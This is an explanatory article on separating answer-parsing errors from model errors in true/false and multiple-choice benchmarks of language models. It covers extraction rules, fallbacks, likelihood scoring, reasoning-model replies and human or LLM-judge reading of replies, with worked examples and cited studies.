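# Separating parsing errors from model errors in true/false tests of language models

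## What is being compared when a true/false answer is scored?

A true/false test of a language model is a list of claims, each with a gold label, which is the answer ("true" or "false") that the test treats as correct. The tester asks the model whether each claim is true, one at a time, and counts how often its answers match the gold labels. Researchers use these tests to find out whether a model repeats common misconceptions, or whether it can tell if a document supports a statement. Developers use the scores to compare models.

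Language models usually answer in sentences, and a test can produce thousands of replies, so a program usually sorts them. The part of the program that looks for an answer in each reply is called the parser. It relies on wording, which is an imperfect guide to what a reply asserts, so it can miss a correct verdict phrased in unexpected words or give a point to a reply that contains no verdict. A model that scores 72 percent may therefore have judged 72 percent of the claims correctly, or it may have judged fewer correctly and gained points from parsing errors. Telling these cases apart requires a second measurement, in which someone reads the full replies and records what each one asserts.

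### One claim, from prompt to score

The test program scores a true/false answer by comparing the gold label with the extracted answer, which is what the program records after parsing the model's reply. Each match earns a point, and the final score is the number of points divided by the number of replies. For example, a prompt might contain the claim "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", which has the gold label "false", and an instruction to answer true or false. Suppose the model replies, "Lightning hits some tall buildings many times a year, so this is a popular myth." The parser searches for "true" or "false" and finds neither, so the program applies its fallback, the rule for replies in which the parser finds no answer. The fallback may record "none", pick a label at random, or fill in a fixed one. If it records "none", the reply gets no point, although any reader would take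 it to mean "false".

Real testing software works in this order too. The steps in lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, the documentation of a widely used testing program, run from dataset to prompt to model to raw response. Next come "filters" (for instance a regular expression, which is a search pattern for text), then the comparison with the gold label, then the average. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the chain as nested functions:

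score(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the dataset, P the prompt, I the step in which the model m generates its reply, E extraction and scoring, and A the averaging. Each function works on the output of the one inside it, so an early fault affects every later stage, and readers cannot tell from the final number where the fault arose. An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks found 15 recurring faults, spread over all five stages. A single choice could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

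A true/false item can go wrong in the model's judgment, which the test exists to examine, but also in the form of the reply. Whether to blame the model for a problem of form is partly a matter of convention. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for its testing framework, Inspect, counts a reply without the required answer pattern as incorrect and logs the reason as an invalid format. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks set out to evaluate obedience to a format, so their own software looks for the meaning of the answer instead. The second convention seems better for a test about truth, since someone who wants to know whether a model endorses a myth does not care how it formats its verdict.

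Parsers can also fail on replies that do what the prompt asked. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked a small model to answer questions and cite its source. Their strict parser kept the citation marker as part of the answer, so the answer no longer matched. It counted 154 of 400 replies correct when the conversation contained no hint, and 0 of 400 when it contained a wrong one. After they deleted the marker and ran the same parser again, all 800 replies were correct. The wrong hint had appeared to lower accuracy by 38.5 points, the kind of effect the study was meant to detect. Looser parsers can instead accept wrong answers. One of the scorers that UK AISI supplies with Inspect checks whether the target text appears anywhere in the reply, so it would find the answer "true" in a reply that calls a claim "untrue".

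A fallback answer, which the scoring program supplies when the parser finds none in the reply, can add points the model didn't earn. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the scoring code of eight benchmarks that ask models questions about images. Six of them use such a fallback, which is how the reply "The object is a nail" was counted as a correct "yes".

The gold label can also be wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) screened 1,749 items from 14 datasets that test whether a document supports a statement. They found 117 items (6.7 percent) with the wrong label and 159 (9.1 percent) that were ambiguous. Human annotators checked only the 344 items that an automatic screen had flagged, so the true figures may be higher. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, a specialized fact-checking model dropped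 from second place to fifth.

Finally, the call to the model can fail, or the reply can be cut short. RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test, ends a reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its first line break came during the reasoning, so the replies came back empty. Berriche and colleagues let the model finish, removed the reasoning before extracting the answer, and recovered 85.9 points. Length limits cause a similar but smaller problem. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), fixed limits cut off 65 percent of replies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and 57 percent on the medical exam MedQA. The parser found no answer in 5.4 to 12.4 percent of MMLU replies, mostly because they had been cut off, and it failed more often on replies from a small model than on those from a large one.

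The score also depends on how the program counts such failures. UK AISI gives the example of a run with four items: one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring, and one unreadable verdict from an LLM judge (a language model that reads and labels other models' replies). Inspect leaves the last two out of the denominator and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the crash had happened while the model was still working, and the program had scored the unfinished work as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3.

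Lost points usually come from the model's wrong answers rather than from parsing errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability study of 18 models, classifies 5,823 failed attempts as 95 percent wrong answers, 3 percent refusals, 2 percent replies that hit the length limit, and 0.1 percent faults in the testing software. An automatic grader decided which answers were wrong, so the 95 percent may include some answers it misread.

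### Two measures and the gap between them

Each claim has a gold label, y. The reply has an extracted answer, e, and a committed answer, s, which is the label that someone reading the whole reply would take as its answer. Both e and s can be true, false or none.

Several kinds of reply have s = none. Pagadala and colleagues distinguish replies that state an inability to answer, replies with no single answer, and failed generations. A hedged answer, which qualifies its verdict or expresses doubt, may or may not commit to an answer. Models differ widely in how often they commit. When the researchers supplied passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, Nemotron committed in 98.6 percent of replies and Gemma in 41.8 percent. A fallback that gives points to uncommitted replies would therefore raise Gemma's score far more than Nemotron's.

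Extraction-based accuracy, P(e = y), is the share of replies whose extracted answer equals the gold label. Semantic agreement, P(s = y), is the share of the same replies whose committed answer equals that label. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), which compares models in English and Bengali, reports a version of each. Its exact-match score credits replies that begin with the expected answer, and an LLM judge estimates how many replies mean the same as the correct answer. The paper also reports a non-compliance rate, the share of replies that begin with no valid answer for the parser to find. The gap between the two scores can't be calculated from this rate, because it doesn't show what those replies asserted.

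That gap has a simple structure. Each measure splits into the replies on which both agree and a remainder:

P(e = y) = P(e = y, s = y) + P(e = y, s ≠ y)

P(s = y) = P(e = y, s = y) + P(e ≠ y, s = y)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared term:

P(e = y) − P(s = y) = P(e = y, s ≠ y) − P(e ≠ y, s = y)

The first term on the right is over-credit, the share of replies that were scored as correct but did not assert the gold label. The second is under-credit, the share that asserted the gold label but were scored as wrong. For any model and parser, extraction-based accuracy therefore equals semantic agreement plus over-credit minus under-credit.

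An invented test with 100 replies shows the bookkeeping.

| What the reply asserts | Scored correct | Scored wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gold label | 58 | 4 | 62 |
| The wrong label | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Neither (no commitment) | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The program's score is 72 percent, while semantic agreement is 62 percent. The program over-credits 14 replies (1 + 13) and under-credits 4, which produces the 10-point difference. Because these errors partly offset each other, the difference is smaller than the number of wrongly scored replies, which is 18.

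Parsing errors in opposite directions can cancel out completely. If the parser had missed 14 of the 62 correct replies instead of 4, the program would have reported 48 + 1 + 13 = 62 percent. This is exactly the semantic agreement, even though 28 of the 100 replies would have been scored wrongly. The errors may not cancel out for another model. Suppose a second model also asserts the gold label 62 times but commits to the wrong label in the other 38 replies. If the parser makes mistakes at the same rates, this model scores about 48 + 2 = 50 percent, 12 points below the first, although both assert the gold label equally often.

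In audited replies, scorers gave some models too much credit and others too little. On MMAD, a set of yes/no questions about defects in industrial parts, Hasan and Lwowski compared the scores of 65 replies from the model Pixtral with a human reading. Eleven replies gave the gold answer, but the scorer marked those and 40 others correct, for a total of 51. On PMC-VQA, a set of medical image questions with about four options each, an LLM judge found that 17 of 48 replies from a Llama model gave the gold answer. The scorer marked only 6 correct, because it missed 15 of those 17 and credited 4 replies that did not give the gold answer. The researchers had picked most of the MMAD replies because the parser failed on them, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about a whole test. The change in direction matters more, because it means that no fixed discount would correct such scores.

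Over-credit and under-credit are both zero if e equals s for every reply. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this standard to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. It counts an extraction as right when it matches the option the reply indicates, or when it is empty because the reply chose no option. Manual checks of 100 outputs per model found at least 98 percent of extractions right. On a sample with that result, a true/false score could differ from semantic agreement by at most two percentage points. However, a small difference does not show that the parser is accurate, because some misreadings don't change the score. For example, a reply that asserts the wrong label gets no point even if the parser finds no label in it.

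The identity does not detect errors in y. When a gold label is wrong, both measures compare the reply with the same wrong answer, so the gap between them can be zero even though both scores are misleading.

### Cohen's kappa

Finding s takes a reader, and readers sometimes disagree. The plain percentage of agreement can flatter them. Suppose two people each label 95 percent of replies "committed" without looking at any. They will agree on about 90.5 percent of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two readers, corrects for this:

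κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall proportion of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart-rate recordings into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85 percent. One calls 30 percent of the recordings abnormal, and the other calls 45 percent abnormal.

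pₑ = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52

κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

Put the other way round, the two disagree about 0.31 times as often as they would by chance.

Hasan and Lwowski asked readers to label each reply with the option it committed to, or as committing to none or several. Two people agreed on 38 of 40 replies (κ = 0.91), and an LLM judge agreed with the human label on 127 of 130 (κ = 0.956). These values are high, but there is no generally accepted cutoff for a good kappa, partly because it depends on how common each label is. Kappa also counts it as agreement when both readers make the same mistake.

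### What a reply asserts and what a model knows

Semantic agreement measures what a model asserts, which may differ from what it knows. A model that guesses on a true/false claim will assert the gold label about half the time, and even a careful reader will mark those guesses correct. A model may also decline to state something it would have stated in response to another prompt. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built around common misconceptions, defines a truthful answer as one that avoids asserting anything false. This definition doesn't require deciding what a model "knows", which Lin, Hilton and Evans thought would be hard to do systematically, given the state of research into how models work inside.

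A model's answers can change even when the evidence stays the same. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron passages that contained the right answer, once on their own and once after a confident wrong answer the model had produced earlier. Accuracy was 16.1 points lower in the second case. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy was 32.9 points lower, with the passages unchanged.

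## How does a scoring program turn a reply into "true" or "false", and where does it fail?

A scoring program needs a parsing rule, which determines what counts as an answer, and a fallback for replies in which the rule finds no answer. A fault in either can change the score even when the model's replies stay the same. Some tests avoid parsing by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false", but that method has its own faults.

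### Parsing rules

The loosest rule is a keyword search. For example, one Inspect scorer marks a reply correct if the correct label appears anywhere in it. By default it ignores capitalization, as UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* explains. It therefore marks "This could be true or false" correct for every claim, because the reply contains both labels.

When a reply contains both "true" and "false", a parser that has to return a single label needs a rule for choosing between them. A first-match rule keeps the earliest label, which suits models that give a verdict and then explain it, but it misreads "Many people think this is true, but it is false." A last-match rule keeps the latest label, which suits models that reason before giving a verdict, but it misreads "False, although many people think it is true." Both rules ignore negation, so they read "not true" as "true".

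A prompt can tell the model to end with a set phrase, such as "ANSWER: false", so that the parser reads only what follows "ANSWER:". The parser then ignores stray uses of "true" in the explanation, but it misses any verdict phrased differently, even slightly. For example, the released parser for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Hasan and Lwowski found the version with parentheses in 460 of the 507 Llama-3.2-11B replies that this parser could not read. When they accepted both versions, the model's accuracy rose from 44.8 to 74.3 percent, with no credit given for the replies that were still unreadable.

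Many programs try several rules in order, from strict to loose. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual multiple-choice test, at first accepted only a letter inside answer tags. After examining how models replied, its developers added rules for a letter with extra text inside the tags, a bare letter, a letter followed by text, and explicit phrases such as "answer is". They calculate scores both with and without the added rules.

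A series of rules like this can parse nearly all replies. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used one on 345,600 replies to a multilingual version of MMLU. Patterns such as a letter followed by punctuation matched 94.1 percent of the replies, and a rule for a letter alone on the first line matched another 4.3 percent. The parser found no option in 1.5 percent.

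The share of replies in which the program finds no answer can be far higher for a particular model and language. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the prompt asked for the final answer in a special box, and a second rule looked for an answer in replies without the box. The program found no answer in 97.99 percent of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies, compared with 13.33 percent of its English ones. The researchers counted these replies as wrong because following instructions depends partly on ability in the language. They also re-scored all the Korean replies with a better parser and concluded that parsing errors were unlikely to be the main reason models ranked differently in the two languages.

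A yes/no parser also has to ignore any "yes" or "no" that isn't the model's answer. The *SEPAL* (2026) parser removes the model's reasoning, looks for a final-answer marker near the end, and keeps the last match of the highest-priority kind. Its developers tested it on explanations that mention "yes" or "no" in passing. During development, they found it too narrow for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, because some replies took forms such as "A: Yes". They corrected the parser and re-scored the stored replies.

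Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one stored set of Qwen3-8B's replies to GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school math problems, with three parsing rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37 percent. Requiring a number after the marker "####" gave 87.87 percent, because some replies had the final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which accepted more forms of answer by looking for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign at the end, gave the lowest score, 54.59 percent, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic.

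Such comparisons take little extra work once the replies have been collected. lm-evaluation-harness's *Filters* explains how to run several rules on the same replies and print a separate score for each.

### Three rules applied to five replies

The table below shows the results of applying three parsing rules by hand to invented replies to the lightning claim, which has the gold label "false". All three rules ignore capitalization and bold type. The first-match rule takes the first whole word "true" or "false", the last-match rule takes the last one, and the required-phrase rule accepts a label only directly after "the answer is".

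| Reply | Committed answer | First match | Last match | Required phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is not true that lightning never strikes twice." | false | true | true | none |
| "Partly true, but it depends on the place." | none | true | true | none |
| "I cannot confirm this." | none | none | none | none |
| "**False**" | false | false | false | none |
| "True or false? Tall buildings get hit many times, so the answer is false." | false | true | false | false |
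| Number that match the gold label | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Semantic agreement is 60 percent, since three of the five replies assert the gold label. If "none" is scored as incorrect, accuracy is 20 percent with first match, 40 percent with last match, and 20 percent with the required phrase. First match and the required phrase reach the same score from different replies, because first match accepts only the bold "False" and the required phrase accepts only the reply that repeats the question.

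If the gold label were "true", the parsing errors would raise measured accuracy instead of lowering it. No reply asserts that label, so semantic agreement would be zero, but first match would mark three replies as correct and last match would mark two. For a model that tends to write "not true", a parser that misses negation understates accuracy on false claims and overstates it on true ones. In a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, these errors could offset each other and be hidden in the average.

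### Fallbacks

The simplest fallback for a reply the parser can't read is to give it no credit, as UK AISI does in Inspect when the required pattern is missing. However, correct answers phrased in unexpected words also get no credit.

A program can also leave unreadable replies out of the score. Suppose it can't read 20 of 100 replies, and 60 of the other 80 are correct. The model scores 60 percent if the unreadable replies count as wrong, and 75 percent if they are left out. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) left out unreadable replies, which made little difference because there were only 71 among 102,048. It used an LLM judge to find the answer in each reply, with parsing rules as a backup.

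Other fallbacks supply a label when the parser finds none. A random label is right about half the time on a true/false test and a quarter of the time with four options, so a model gains points when the parser fails. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, tries several patterns and chooses a random option if the model gives no answer. Its first pattern matched over 95 percent of replies from most models, but only about 70 to 80 percent of those from two DeepSeek models. When a model departs from the expected wording, the later rules score more of its replies, so faults in those rules affect its score more.

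Some scoring programs give every unreadable reply the same default label. POPE, a yes/no test of whether a model wrongly reports objects in an image, defaults to "yes". Its scoring script splits the reply's first sentence at the spaces and records "no" only if one of the resulting words is exactly "No", "no" or "not". An empty reply and "There isn't one" therefore both count as "yes". So does a "No" in bold, because the asterisks that mark bold type stay attached to the word.

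The least obvious fallback picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply. MMAD's scorer does this with a function from Python's *difflib*, a standard library for comparing texts. The function calculates

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters that it finds in the same order, and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. By default it ignores any option with a similarity below 0.6. MMAD sets this cutoff to zero, so even an unrelated reply produces an answer.

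For example, "I cannot confirm this." has 22 characters. The function matches two of them with "true" (t and r) and two with "false" (f and s). The similarity is 4/26 = 0.154 for "true" and 4/27 = 0.148 for "false", so the function picks "true" only because it is shorter. If the options are "True" and "False", the capital T has no match. The similarities become 2/26 = 0.077 and 4/27 = 0.148, and the function picks "False".

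The fallback, which decides how to score replies the parser can't label, can affect the score more than the parser does. In the table above, the required-phrase rule leaves four of the five replies as "none". Giving those four no credit produces a score of 20 percent, labeling them at random produces 60 percent on average, and labeling them all "false" produces 100 percent. The random-label average matches the semantic agreement here only by coincidence.

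### Likelihood scoring

Likelihood scoring reads no text. The program gives the model a prompt and calculates how probable each possible answer is as the continuation. It then records the most probable one:

e = the label c in {true, false} with the highest log P(c | prompt)

If a label has several tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), the program adds up their log-probabilities. This is the standard method for multiple-choice tasks in lm-evaluation-harness. A worked example in the harness's *Your First Task* sets up BoolQ this way, with the choices "no" and "yes".

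The method needs no fallback, because one label always has the higher probability, but the model cannot decline or qualify its answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.03 to "true", 0.02 to "false", and 0.95 to other openings, such as "It depends". The program records "true", although the model would probably have written something else. Even when a model's full reply contains a verdict, that verdict may differ from the label that was more probable at the start.

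A model's preference for particular answer tokens can also distort its score. Hasan and Lwowski tested Llama on OmniMedVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medical images. The model's most probable answer was the letter A on 459 of 600 items, although A was correct on 29 percent. Llama scored 40.3 percent under likelihood scoring and 56.5 percent under the benchmark's closest-spelling rule.

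The prompt's format also affects the score. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. Parsing its written answers gave an accuracy of 77.2 percent, and likelihood scoring with a plain prompt and five solved examples gave 75.8 percent. Verma then put the questions in a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and compared the likelihoods of the answer letters at the first position in the reply. Accuracy fell to 21.1 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because the answer letter didn't reliably come first in that format. The gap between parsing written answers and likelihood scoring with a chat template was 12.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B.

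### The effect of fallbacks on identical replies

Hasan and Lwowski provide the most detailed evidence on fallbacks. They ran the released scoring code of eight benchmarks on stored replies from five open models that accept images: Pixtral-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They changed the fallback but kept the replies the same, so any difference in score came from the fallback.

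| Benchmark | What the scorer does when the parser fails |
|---|---|
| MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA | Picks the option with the closest spelling |
| MMMU, ScienceQA | Picks a random option |
| POPE | Records "yes" |
| MathVista | Picks the closest spelling, after a language model has tried to extract the answer |
| MathVision | Gives no credit |

On MMAD's 1,670 items, Pixtral scored 65.6 percent when replies without an option letter were scored by the closest-spelling fallback, and 44.4 percent when they got no credit. Llama scored 74.1 and 52.2 percent. The other three models always gave a letter, so their scores didn't change. The prompt asked for the letter alone, but Pixtral failed to give one on 489 items. One of its replies was "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." Raising the length limit from 16 to 64 tokens only shrank the gaps to 18.3 points for Pixtral and 17.1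 for Llama, so short limits were not the main cause.

Compared with giving no credit, the number of points that a fallback adds depends on two rates:

added accuracy = non-compliance rate × share of fallback labels that match the gold label

For Pixtral on MMAD, this is 0.293 × 0.724 = 0.212. The fallback was right on far more than half of these replies because it tended to return the more common gold answer. Random labels add less, especially when there are more than two options. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the parser failed on a similar share of Gemma's replies (27 percent), but the random fallback added only 4 points.

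Some of the added points might be deserved, since a reply can contain a correct answer that the parser missed. To check this, Hasan and Lwowski used their readers' labels of which answer, if any, each reply gave. The readers saw the question, the options and the full reply, but not the gold label or any score. The MMAD sample contained 110 replies that the parser couldn't read and 20 that it could, half of them from Pixtral and half from Llama. One of the two human readers was an author of the study, and the other didn't know its hypothesis. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled the same replies under the same instructions. It disagreed with the human labels on three borderline replies (κ = 0.956), including a hedge and an answer buried in other text.

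Only 23 percent of the 110 unreadable replies committed to an option, but the closest-spelling fallback scored 72 percent of the 110 as correct. Since 17 percent stated the gold answer in words, at least 55 percent received points they hadn't earned. Giving unreadable replies no points would have wrongly failed that 17 percent, but the score would have been much closer to the share of replies that gave the gold answer.

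On PMC-VQA, the closest-spelling rule could also lower scores. The scorer compares spellings for every reply and can override the parser even when the parser has found a clear answer. For Llama, the fallback added 2 points, but overriding the parser removed 21, a net loss of 19. On 153 of 600 questions, the scorer replaced an answer that the parser had read correctly. Pixtral gained 9.7 points from the fallback and lost 2.2 from overriding.

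The fallback also under-credited some replies. In the PMC-VQA audit, the scorer missed 15 correct answers from Llama. In 11 of these cases, the parser couldn't read the reply and the fallback picked a wrong option. These labels came from the LLM judge, whose agreement with a human on 60 replies was lower here (κ = 0.84). Most disagreements were about whether a reply committed to no option or to several, which doesn't affect over-credit or under-credit. Combining those two labels raised kappa to 0.95.

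The other benchmarks help separate the effect of unreadable replies from that of the fallback. POPE's default "yes" added at most 2.5 points, because the parser failed on no more than about 5 percent of any model's replies. On MathVision, a set of math problems with images, the parser failed on 54 to 69 percent of replies, but the scorer gave them no credit, so the fallback added nothing. On MathVista, another visual math test, matching by closest spelling would have added 10 points if the scorer had applied it to the raw replies, but it added only 0.9 because a language model extracted the answers first.

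These results come from image tasks and small open models, which the researchers compressed to fit on a single 16 GB graphics card. The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models, which may follow format instructions more reliably. Changing the fallback alone did not robustly change the ranking of models. Changing the parser had a stronger effect. When the researchers accepted both answer formats on ScienceQA, Llama moved from last place to fourth.

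### Models that reason before they answer

The parsing rule can change the score even when every reply contains a readable answer. Hasan and Lwowski also used MMAD to test Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The parser found an option letter in every reply, so the fallback never ran. But the reasoning repeated the list of options before reaching an answer, so the score depended on which letter the parser kept.

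MMAD's developers released 13 testing programs. Eleven keep the last letter in a reply and two keep the first. On identical replies, keeping the last letter gave a score of 78.4 percent and keeping the first gave 68.9 percent, a gap of 9.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 13.1). The last letter matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 replies the researchers compared. Hasan and Lwowski therefore recommend that benchmarks report where in the reply the parser takes the answer from, the non-compliance rate, and the score under at least two rules.

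Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, found larger differences in text-only models. They applied five parsing rules to five reasoning models and gave no credit when a rule found no answer. One rule required a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", and another looked for an option letter in parentheses. A third read an answer field requested by an extra instruction in the prompt. The remaining two accepted a wider set of phrases, such as "X is the correct answer", or took the last capital letter that stood alone.

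The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. It also includes the parser that lm-evaluation-harness provides for this test.

| Parsing rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Letter in parentheses | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Requested answer field | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 |
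| Last single capital letter | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
| Wider set of phrases | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Parser provided for MMLU-Pro | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 |

The smallest model ranks first under the fixed-phrase rule, the middle one under the requested-field rule, and the largest under the other rules. The ranking on the original MMLU also changed with the rule. This is compatible with the stable rankings Hasan and Lwowski found, because they held the parser fixed and changed only what happened after it failed.

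The rules can give different results on the same reply. One reply from Qwen3-32B ended with "the correct answer is:" and the text of an option, inside formatting commands. The fixed-phrase rule found no match, the wider set of phrases matched an answer in the middle of the reasoning, and the last-capital rule extracted a "C" that was a unit of measurement. When a question asks for the incorrect option, a parser may also extract an option that the reasoning had called correct.

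Unfinished reasoning is harder to score because it may not contain a final answer. Between 2.8 and 6.8 percent of the MMLU replies were still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens. The last-capital rule still extracted an answer from over 95 percent of Qwen3-8B's unfinished replies, and 42.1 percent of them earned a point. Some of the extracted letters may have been options mentioned in the reasoning, not final answers. Verma ran the same model with a limit of 256 tokens, and the reasoning used up the limit in every reply, leaving no final answer. The model still scored 8.4 percent, so the parser must have credited text from the unfinished reasoning.

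Jo and colleagues suggest a method called Answer Regeneration, which asks the model for its answer again by giving it the original prompt and its own reply, followed by "Answer:". The program then parses the new, shorter output or compares the probabilities of the options. On MMLU, each model scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher with this method than with the best parsing rule for that model, and the three Qwen3 models ranked in order of size.

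Higher scores and a plausible ranking are weak evidence that regeneration reads replies correctly, because a second attempt at the question could produce both. Jo and colleagues provide better evidence from a human check. They labeled 300 replies on which regeneration and the parser disagreed, and the labels matched the regenerated answer far more often than the parser's. Small models also regenerated answers nearly as well as large ones. When Gemma-3-1B read the replies of Qwen3-32B, the score was 86.9 percent, compared with 87.1 percent when Qwen3-32B read its own. This suggests that most of the answers were already in the replies, since a model that small would be unlikely to work them out itself. But a regenerated answer can differ from the one the reply stated, and the method can supply an answer when the reasoning stopped before reaching one. In those cases, the score doesn't measure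 what the reply asserted.

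## How can one establish what a reply actually said?

A person, an LLM judge, or a small classifier trained for the job can read a reply and identify its committed answer. A tester can also use a parser for the easy replies and send the rest to a judge. Each method first requires clear instructions about what to record.

### What to ask the reader

The obvious method is to check whether the reply matches the correct answer. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a language model for European languages, LLM judges receive the question, the reply and the correct answer, and respond "True" if the reply and the correct answer mean the same. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) use a similar prompt in *KCSAT-ML* for mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. The comparison makes sense there because a judge has to recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number.

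A true/false test has only two possible answers, so the tester can ask a reader which label each reply asserts without revealing the gold label. A reader who knows the gold label is more likely to find it in an ambiguous reply. If the reader records only whether a reply matches the gold label, the tester also can't distinguish replies that assert the wrong label from replies that assert neither. Recording the asserted label also helps when a gold label turns out to be wrong, because the tester can correct it and recalculate the score without having anyone reread the replies.

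Even when the gold label is hidden, an LLM judge may be able to supply the correct answer itself, for example that lightning can strike the same place twice. It could then attribute that answer to a reply that doesn't state it. A tester can check for this with invented replies, some that assert the wrong label for a well-known claim and some that assert no label.

The reader also needs more labels than "true" and "false". Without a "no answer" label, the reader has to guess what "I cannot confirm this" asserts, which repeats the mistake of a parser that falls back on a guess. A "contradictory" label covers replies such as "True. Tall buildings get hit many times a year, so the claim is wrong." Neither kind of reply commits to an answer, but separating them is useful because a contradictory reply contains a verdict that a parser may extract and score as correct.

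An LLM judge should also quote the words it relied on. A program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the reply, and a person can check the label without reading the whole reply. A judge that labels "I cannot confirm this" as "false" would have to quote words that don't support the label. The benefit is plausible, but none of these studies measured it, and *EuroLLM-22B* tells its judges not to explain themselves. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were no more accurate when they could reason before giving a verdict, so a quotation may help people catch errors more than it helps the judge avoid them.

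Finally, the judge should not know which model wrote the reply. Park and colleagues hid both the model's name and how much reasoning it had been allowed to do, so that the judge could not favor a particular system. The judge may still make more errors on some models than on others, since models write in different styles and some styles are harder to read.

### Human readers

Researchers usually check the other methods against human labels, but people misread replies too. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 11 people mark 3,212 replies as correct or incorrect and compared their marks with those of an LLM judge, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. The two agreed on 97.5 percent. The researchers then sorted the 80 disagreements by cause:

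| Cause of disagreement | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| The reply could reasonably count as right or wrong | 33 |
| A long reply with several partial answers confused the judge | 22 |
| The person misread the reply | 19 |
| The judge misread the reply | 17 |
| The reply and the correct answer differed subtly in meaning | 9 |

Plain misreadings were about as common among the human readers as in the judge's output. Two people therefore need to read at least some replies independently, so that the tester can see how often careful readers differ. In the largest category, where a reply could reasonably count either way, a third reader won't settle the matter, but a more precise instruction might.

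### LLM judges and trained classifiers

People can't read every reply in a large test, so software does most of the reading, and some programs do it much better than others. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues collected replies from 36 models on 15 tests and compared several methods of reading them, using Nemotron's marks as the standard. The table shows the results for a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

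| Method | Agreement with Nemotron (%) |
|---|---|
| Parser that looks for "Final answer:" | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as judge | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training on the task | 94.8 |
| JudgeLM-33B, a model built for judging | 65.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B as judge | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 98.9 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge, a trained classifier | 98.6 |

Replacing a parser with a judge can make the scores less accurate. The smallest untrained judge did little better than chance, and a much larger one designed for judging also did worse than the parser. Among general-purpose judges, accuracy improved little beyond about 10 billion parameters.

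BERT-as-a-Judge is a small classifier, with 210 million parameters, that takes in a question, a reply and the correct answer, and outputs the probability that the reply is correct. The researchers trained it for about 20 GPU hours on about a million examples that Nemotron had marked. For multiple-choice tests, training on 100,000 examples for two hours worked about as well. The classifier takes roughly 200 milliseconds per reply on a laptop processor. Its training data did not include TruthfulQA, so its accuracy on that test did not come from having seen the questions.

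The classifier should be trained on replies like those it will read. On free-form multiple-choice replies, a version trained on replies in a set format was 94.0 percent accurate, while one trained on free-form replies was 97.6 percent accurate. The latter was also 97.4 percent accurate on formatted replies.

Because the classifier learned from Nemotron, its agreement with Nemotron overstates its agreement with people. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a correction. Let A be the classifier's agreement with the judge, and ρ the judge's agreement with people. If the two kinds of error are independent, the classifier's agreement with people is

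ρA + (1 − ρ)(1 − A)

The second term covers cases where both go wrong but the classifier still agrees with the person. On TruthfulQA, Nemotron agreed with people on 96.3 percent of replies, so the estimate is 0.963 × 0.986 + 0.037 × 0.014 = 0.95. That is still good, but it means about 5 disagreements per 100 replies, rather than the 1.4 implied by the table.

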